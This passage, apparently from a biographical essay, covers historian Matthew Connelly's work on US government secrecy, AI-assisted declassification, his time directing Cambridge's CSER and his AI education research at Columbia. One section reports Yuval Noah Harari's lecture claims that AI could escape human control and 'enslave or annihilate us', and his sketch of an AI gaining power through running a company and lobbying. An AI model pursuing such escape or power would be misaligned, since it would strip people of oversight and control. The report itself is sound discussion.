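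Connelly's most alarming nuclear case concerns the "pre-delegation" orders issued by Eisenhower's administration, which allowed military commanders to use nuclear weapons on their own authority if they thought the country was under attack. Eisenhower feared a surprise Soviet strike that would leave the United States unable to retaliate, and he hoped the orders would also reassure America's allies. Connelly says that when Kennedy took office and became alarmed at the idea, the military denied having any such orders. Connelly calls this a clear lie, told to protect the commanders' power to start a nuclear war.

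If he is right, the officers went well beyond a "need to know" rule, which limits access but does not permit lying to the commander-in-chief. But the case shows a weakness in the president's supposed control of secrets. A new president can see any document he asks for but depends on subordinates to tell him which documents exist.

### Why too many secrets are hard to keep

Every classified record needs secure storage, and every official who works with such records needs a clearance. According to the book's notes, about 1.3 million people have top-secret clearances. Any of them could leak, and most of what they handle is, in Connelly's word, "banal", so they can no longer tell from the markings what needs care. Tumin interviewed Connelly just after Jack Teixeira, a Massachusetts Air National Guardsman, became the centre of a leak of confidential documents on the Discord chat service. Connelly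 said classified papers turn up in strange places because there are so many of them.

Nuclear information gets the most expensive protection. In 1998 Congress passed the Kyl-Lott amendments, which sent reviewers back through historical records to look for stray nuclear secrets. The National Security Archive, a private group that campaigns for the release of government records, says the programme made no attempt to separate valid nuclear secrets from obsolete ones. In his notes, Connelly puts the programme's cost at $3,313 a page in 2006, a figure that presumably counts only the pages reviewers pulled.

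Many of the secrets they found were trivial. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Secrecy Policy Relaxed, a Bit* (2016), the government had until then classified the fact that a retired nuclear weapon had once been at an American site that has since closed. Reviewers kept finding such facts, and each one delayed a release.

Connelly contrasts this effort with the accidental release of the sniper manuals and explosives recipes. Defenders of page-by-page review could answer that one leaked bomb design would do more harm than many sniper manuals. The strength of that objection depends on how likely reviewers are to find a bomb design in, say, a forty-year-old military service record. Connelly calls the risk "infinitesimal" but gives no estimate.

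### The backlog

In March 2015 Connelly and Richard Immerman, a historian at Temple University, published "What Hillary Clinton's Emails Really Reveal" in the *New York Times*. According to the American Historical Association's *Members Pen Op-Ed in New York Times on Electronic Records Management* (2015), the article was about the National Archives' difficulty in processing electronic records. Connelly's book reports that the government declassified 204 million pages in 1997 and 44 million in 2016, a drop of 78 per cent, and that spending on the work fell from $150 million ($229 million adjusted for inflation) to $107 million.

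Lower spending therefore explains only part of the decline. Spending roughly halved in real terms, but the cost per released page also rose, from about $1.10 to $2.40. The Kyl-Lott reviews, which began in between, may account for some of that increase. In 2017 the government spent $18.4 billion on protecting secrets and a little over 0.5 per cent as much on declassification.

Nobody knows how many secrets the government now creates. Officials reported more than 95 million classification decisions in 2012, about three every second. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system, has since stopped counting. Its director, Mark Bradley, announced this in July 2022, writing, "We can no longer keep our heads above the tsunami."

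The *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), gives no total for new secrets or for pages released. It reports that 1,661 officials had the authority to decide that something was secret in the first place, well below the 3,000 or so that Connelly mentioned to Columbia Magazine. These officials record their decisions in classification guides, which everyone else is supposed to follow. ISOO examined nine guides and found fault with eight. The equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff worked on declassification, 539 of them on requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for government records.

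Even the cost figures have become unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether spending or bookkeeping had changed. White House staff began overhauling the classification rules in June 2022, but according to the report, this led to no new policies.

### Machines that sort secrets

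Connelly proposes using algorithms trained on millions of past decisions to rank records by likely sensitivity. Human reviewers would concentrate on the highest-ranked records, and the government would release the rest much faster. He doubts that new rules alone would help, since officials have always found ways round them. He wants Congress to use its control of the budget to make transparency a priority.

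The State Department has built something close to this. The department (2024) says that in a three-month pilot that began in late 2022, it trained a model on cables from 1995–97 that human reviewers had marked "declassify" or "exempt". The model scores each new cable between 0 and 1, with scores near 0 meaning "likely declassify" and scores near 1 meaning "likely exempt". The results came in January 2023, and the department made the programme permanent. The department's pilots declassified more than 78,000 cables, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*.

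ExecutiveGov's *Eric Stein Says State Department Used AI, Machine Learning in Declassification Pilot* reports an accuracy of 97 per cent. As with History Lab's own tests, this figure is hard to interpret without the share of cables that the reviewers had exempted. It also measures agreement with those reviewers, so if they were too cautious, as Connelly believes, a model that imitates them well will be too cautious as well. The department has staff check samples of the results, and according to FedScoop, it can retrain the model if they overrule it often enough. An article published by the American Historical Association raises the further problem that the model learned from the cables and security concerns of one period, and both change over time.

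Pressure to rely on such tools is growing. Timothy Kootz, a State Department official, told a panel that he expected the cable workload to grow fivefold in the coming years (Federal News Network, 2026). He said AI already reviewed cables faster and more consistently than a human team.

Other agencies are at earlier stages. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a July 2025 visit to the CIA, which demonstrated several tools for speeding up declassification. The board, which advises the president and Congress, also heard from a research laboratory that was testing AI models on real data. The Defense Department is more cautious. In slides that the board published in 2024, the department proposed letting software predict some exemptions but said others "will always require human review".

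AI can also increase secrecy. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that the Air Force's Project Battering Ram is digitising hundreds of classification guides and aims eventually to build a system that makes classification decisions on its own. ISOO's nine guides came from other agencies, but if the Air Force's have similar faults, the software will apply those faults to every document it processes. In September 2026, Dent warned in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* that using AI to answer FOIA requests might lead agencies to withhold even more.

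Some records stay secret for reasons other than slow review. In its May 2026 report, the board was still asking for the release of a summary of what presidents were told about al-Qaeda in intelligence briefings during the three years before September 2001. The 9/11 Commission wrote the summary and wanted it made public. A person could review its 7,000 words in an afternoon.

### Reception

The book reached the shortlist for the Cundill History Prize, an international award for historical writing. Still North Books, a bookseller, quotes Tim Weiner's review in the *New York Times*, which credited Connelly with defining "an existential crisis: the suppression of American history". Weiner thought that the culture of secrecy had also become a culture of destruction. Connelly told Tumin, for example, that the Pentagon had destroyed all its records of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's meetings going back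 to the Second World War.

Schoenfeld praised the chapters on the CIA's medical experiments and on secrecy as a cover for blunders. But he found conspiratorial thinking throughout and called the "dark state" a left-wing version of the "deep state". Connelly's distinction between the two answers part of this charge, since he blames presidents for the system rather than a cabal defying them. It is a weaker defence of his claim that Pentagon officials deliberately exaggerated Soviet bomber and missile numbers in the 1950s to get more money. Schoenfeld attributes the high estimates to poor information, Soviet deception and honest fear. The inflated estimates alone do not show which explanation is right. The Bulwark later withdrew Schoenfeld's criticism about the history of the Espionage Act and apologised for attributing to Connelly an error he had not made.

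On the technical remedy, Schoenfeld wrote that he would not entrust "life-and-death decisions" about secrets to ChatGPT or similar programs. Connelly had proposed a system that ranks records by sensitivity and leaves the most sensitive to people, and the State Department had finished testing one a month before the review appeared. Like History Lab's classifier, such a system would still miss some secrets, which would be ranked too low for human review and released unread.

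Check thought the use of algorithms was perhaps the most worthwhile thing in the book, but he found the data science thin. He said that one chapter contained no experiment and that many of the conclusions were only loosely connected to the computing. Readers had to go to History Lab's website for the statistics. He also asked whether training on a handful of declassified collections had skewed the programs, as training on mugshots can skew facial recognition. History Lab cannot easily fix any such skew because it has no lawful access to the records that reviewers withheld, whereas the State Department can train on both released and withheld records.

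Check also complained that the book mentions ISOO about as often as UFOs and largely ignores the records officers, lawyers and appeal procedures that are supposed to correct the system from inside. Connelly had told Columbia Magazine that ISOO was "tiny, underfunded, and effectively powerless". It inspected five agencies in the 2024 fiscal year.

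## Directing the Cambridge centre, then AI work at Columbia

In 2009, the year Connelly gave up his book on Pentagon forecasting, he took charge of the Hertog Global Strategy Initiative, Columbia's research programme on planetary threats. He has taught courses called "The History of the End of the World" and "The Future as History" and has often taught with specialists in pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and religious violence. He also worked for the Department of Homeland Security on a team that forecast long-range threats to critical infrastructure.

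CSER (2023) listed all this when it announced on 15 May 2023 that Connelly would become its director in July. Martin Rees, the astronomer who co-founded the centre, welcomed him as an eminent historian with "sustained and effective involvement in policy issues" and expected him to give CSER's work "a major stimulus". Connelly took over from the interim director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who stayed on to focus on AI governance and safety research.

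Connelly was in one respect a surprising choice, since CSER exists to warn of catastrophes and *Fatal Misconception* is about the harm that people did because they were sure one was coming. But he has never argued that such warnings are always wrong, and he has argued that the government had good warnings of Pearl Harbor and mishandled them. His next book, whose working subject is "the history of the end of the world", will take up both problems by examining how big institutions have predicted and prepared for the worst threats.

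In November 2023 he said he was basing the book on the four horsemen of the apocalypse and "looking at nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, and lastly apocalyptic movements". AI is not one of the four topics. CSER still described the book as in progress after he had left.

### Eighteen months at Cambridge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI and other powerful technologies, helped pay for the directorship. According to its grant notice *University of Cambridge*, dated 5 July 2023, its support over the previous year had allowed CSER to fund a director for five years. The notice also lists a recommended grant of $1,000,000 to the centre, but does not present that sum as the cost of the directorship.

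Connelly took over a centre that worked on a wide range of subjects. In 2022 its researchers had produced 24 publications, including widely covered papers on catastrophic climate change and on huge volcanic eruptions, and had advised the United Nations, the World Health Organization and several governments. The news that CSER posted in early 2024 was similarly broad, covering the role of computing power in AI governance, resettlement after a volcanic eruption in Goma, and the Doomsday Clock.

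The main institutional change during his time there was Cambridge's launch of the Institute for Technology and Humanity in November 2023. The institute brought CSER together with two centres that work on AI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its director, Stephen Cave, told BBC News in *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* that technology can easily provoke "the collapse of democracy and all-out war". CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) adds that the British government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks the day after the launch. The university's master's degree in the ethics of AI, the first in the UK, was already running when the institute launched, according to ITV News' *University of Cambridge launches AI research centre to ensure technology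 benefits humanity* (2023).

On 9 September 2024 Columbia named Connelly Vice Dean for AI Initiatives. His Cambridge directorship ended in January 2025, about eighteen months into a post funded for five years. CSER's profile of him doesn't give a reason for his departure or name a successor, and Columbia's announcement doesn't mention Cambridge.

### Remarks on AI as an existential risk

Most of Connelly's known remarks on AI as a threat to humanity come from the evening of 27 February 2024, when CSER and King's College, Cambridge, hosted a lecture by Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*. Connelly and Gillian Tett, the provost of King's, joined the discussion afterwards. At the event, Rees announced that Harari was joining CSER, in a post CSER describes as the first in the new institute's Distinguished Fellowship programme. Speech-recognition software produced the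 transcript in circulation, so the quotations may be slightly off.

In *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, Harari named three existential threats: ecological collapse, AI and global war. He thought AI might escape human control within a few years and "either enslave or annihilate us". But he considered preventing war the key to dealing with the other two, because countries fighting each other cannot cooperate on climate or AI.

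Connelly agreed in part. He expected a global conflict to speed up the development of military AI, which he said was already happening. He was less sure that war would make climate change worse. He had just heard an estimate that even a blockade of Taiwan could cost the world 10 per cent of its GDP, and he said the last real progress on climate change came when the economy shrank during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a useful reminder that one risk does not always worsen another, but it offers little comfort, because emissions rebounded as soon as economies reopened. Connelly himself limited the claim to the early effects.

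His comments on people who want AI to advance as fast as possible were more distinctive. Harari had suggested that humanity might unite against AI as it would against an alien invasion. Connelly recalled that Ronald Reagan once asked Mikhail Gorbachev about such an invasion, and Gorbachev had to agree that their countries would join forces. But this time, Connelly said, "there are some humans who seem to be welcoming the invaders". These "accelerationists" reminded him of past millenarian movements, whose followers expected an apocalypse to bring about a better world. Some accelerationists also consider it a kind of prejudice, "speciesism", to prefer humans to their successors. Harari agreed, and called the fantasy of a perfect world the most dangerous idea people have ever had.

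The comparison suggests that AI might enter Connelly's book under the fourth horseman. It is limited as an argument about AI, though, because how some enthusiasts think has no bearing on whether the technology is dangerous. Sceptics make the same comparison with people who warn of an AI apocalypse, who also expect the world as we know it to end soon. Connelly applied it only to those who look forward to that end.

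Later an audience member asked what use it was to speculate about the future. Connelly defended Harari by saying that his books are mostly histories of the present. He had searched them for a description of what an AI insurrection would be like, and told the audience, "You're not going to find it, actually." Harari had sketched one that same evening. He said that American law already treats corporations as persons, so an AI that ran a company could own property, give money to politicians and lobby for more rights, and that AIs are much easier to multiply than people.

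Connelly also gave a reason for historians to study extreme risks. Political scientists tell him they can explain 97 per cent of the variation across hundreds of wars, but he asks what that is worth if the exceptions are the First, Second and Third World Wars. Any forecast of human extinction has the same problem, because a model that fits ordinary cases very well can still miss the only one that matters.

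That is a thin record for a former director of an existential risk centre. He did not estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is, explain how an AI might escape control or propose any rules for AI companies. When Tett asked whether he feared losing his job to a bot, he answered "Not yet." CSER's news page lists his appearance on the podcast *Something You Should Know* in March 2024 but doesn't give the subject. His colleagues wrote a good deal about AI, but he did not necessarily share their views.

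### AI companies and the university

At Columbia he turned to what AI does to universities, and he has been much more outspoken on this subject. His job involves developing undergraduate courses with the engineering school, coordinating the university's discussions of AI and advising on policy. When Columbia appointed him, it singled out the concern that AI companies were training their models on academic labour and that universities needed their own strategy for "capitalizing on the value of our scholarship". This is an objection to the terms of the exchange, so a university that held this view could still sign a contract with an AI company that paid enough.

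The *New York Times* published Connelly's essay "A.I. Companies Are Eating Higher Education" on 12 February 2026. Six days later Inside Higher Ed published Kathryn Palmer's interview with him, "Why One AI Administrator Is Skeptical of AI". In it he doubted that AI tools improve learning and worried that students were "losing the ability to think for themselves". He also pointed out that people selling educational technology had been wrong many times before.

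His most quoted line from the interview is "It's like they're eating the seed grain." Farmers who eat the grain they saved for sowing have nothing to plant. The image fits the companies well because their models were trained on the writing of people whom universities had taught to think, and if students stop learning to think, there will be less such writing to train on. It also fits students and universities if they give up the work that builds ability in exchange for quick results.

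NRAT's *СКЕПСИС ЩОДО ШІ* ("Scepticism about AI"), a Ukrainian summary of the interview, reports Connelly's view that language models can deepen learning when students use them with a teacher who experiments, checks the results and analyses them critically. In his view, mass use without such guidance does not give good results, and universities are adopting the tools faster than anyone can learn their long-term effects.

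In a history seminar Connelly taught, students used chatbots to search thousands of government documents for hidden connections between politicians and events, as he does in his research. He tells them that he is amazed by what AI can do and by "the outrageous errors it makes".

Allen Taylor replied to the interview two days after it appeared, in *HEat Index, Issue 95* (2026), a newsletter from Evisions, which sells software to universities. He agreed with Connelly about the classroom, writing that decades of research on memory have found that people tend to retain less under conditions that make learning feel easy. He thought the burden of proof should lie with the companies, because "this time is different" is not evidence. But he wanted a sharper line between a historian who uses professional skill to run machine learning over an archive and a student who has a chatbot write a paper, and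 so skips the practice she would need to judge its work. Taylor also defended using AI to run a university, as opposed to teaching in one. That distinction is sensible, though his employer has an interest in it.

#### The case for working with the companies

The strongest opposing case comes from Connelly's own university. The dean of Columbia Business School has said it would be "a disservice to students" not to equip them fully to use AI before they enter the job market. Machajewski (2026) points out in *What Columbia Just Made the Rest of Higher Education Argue About* that this makes teaching AI a duty, so a university that leaves it out has failed its students. Vishal Misra, Connelly's counterpart at the engineering school, compares software engineers to conductors who must now direct and judge large amounts of AI-written code. In the autumn of 2026 Columbia opened a master's degree in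 artificial intelligence, which six of its schools run together.

Universities also cannot easily do this alone. Hollis Robbins, who accuses higher education of carrying on as if nothing had happened, notes that industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable AI models released in 2025. Most professors have had to learn the technology while teaching it. In Education Next's *Educators Must Adapt to AI, but They Need Help*, a professor who attended a faculty roundtable at OpenAI argues that the company is missing a chance to guide universities through the change. The professor went home "really depressed" after OpenAI's staff presented their vision of an "AI Native Institution".

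These arguments show that some students need to learn AI and that teachers need help with it, but it doesn't follow that a university needs a partnership with an AI company. Columbia professors now commonly open a chatbot in a lecture and have the class pick apart its mistakes, which takes no special agreement. The business dean and Connelly are also talking about different students. An MBA student usually has a degree and some years of work experience, and can often tell when a chatbot's market analysis is poor, while a first-year undergraduate is still learning how to judge an argument.

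The companies' motives also matter. *Big AI vs academia* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, argues that universities are valuable to AI companies as demanding early users who can prove what the technology is worth. The companies do well whether AI competes with universities as a substitute or universities rebuild their work around it and become customers. That is a good reason to read the companies' contracts carefully, but it does not prove that students learn less.

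Some academics think both camps exaggerate. A historian writing for the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) calls AI a "nuisance" to allow for when designing a syllabus, and says professors need only make a few adjustments and can keep largely the same methods and goals. If that is right, the companies are not eating higher education. Settling the matter requires knowing what students do with chatbots, which Connelly has been trying to find out.

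### The first-year survey and trial

For several semesters Connelly has worked with Nicole Wallack, who directs Columbia's Undergraduate Writing Program, and Adam Brown, an education specialist at its Center for Teaching and Learning. They survey first-year students anonymously about how they use AI in writing assignments, and are running a randomised controlled trial of several teaching methods developed at Columbia to see whether any makes students rely less on chatbots. According to Columbia Magazine's *Chatbots Have Entered the Classroom. What Happens Next?* (2026), it is the largest study of its kind in the United States.

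In a trial like this, researchers choose at random which students get a new teaching method. Chatbots change so fast that if the researchers compared this year's students with last year's, they could not tell the effect of the teaching from the effect of a better chatbot. Random assignment also matters because students who chose a course designed to discourage AI would probably be less keen on AI to begin with.

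The magazine does not describe the methods being tested, but it describes exercises that two instructors in the writing programme, Kirkwood Adams and Maria Baker, have designed. In one, students choose a subject they know intimately, such as a television series, and list the most interesting things about it. They then ask a chatbot for its own list at least ten times, starting a new conversation each time. The chatbot's answers are generic and much alike, and students see what they would lose by letting it write for them. The exercise requires no policing, which Columbia's instructors have found slow and unreliable.

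The team had released no findings by August 2026 because the trial was still running, but it expected to release them within months. Connelly did describe some early survey results. He said students hardly ever hand in an essay written entirely by AI. More often they use it to come up with ideas, find sources or copyedit. When short of time, they may have it summarise a book they have not read, write an outline or draft a conclusion. He also said that many students worry about its effect on their learning and are "choosing to use it less in their schoolwork, over time".

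Students who notice the danger and cut back do not seem to be losing the ability to think for themselves, but this is compatible with the February essay's claim. "Many" gives no figure, and use could have risen among less worried students. A student might also write most of the sentences herself but leave the ideas, sources and conclusion to AI, and so skip a large part of the thinking in an essay. The accusation in the February essay's title is also against companies, whose conduct does not improve because some of their customers have doubts.

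The team said its preliminary data had challenged some of its assumptions, so Connelly may have softened his view between February and August, though he has not said so.

Even the finished trial could be hard to interpret if it relies on what students report. Anonymity removes the fear of punishment, but students may still forget or flatter themselves. After weeks of hearing that chatbots make writing generic, they may use them less, or they may report less use because they have become embarrassed about it. Random assignment does not solve this, because only the students who had the new teaching would feel that embarrassment. The researchers could check by comparing drafts or having students write under supervision, which would also test whether those who relied less on chatbots had learned to write better.
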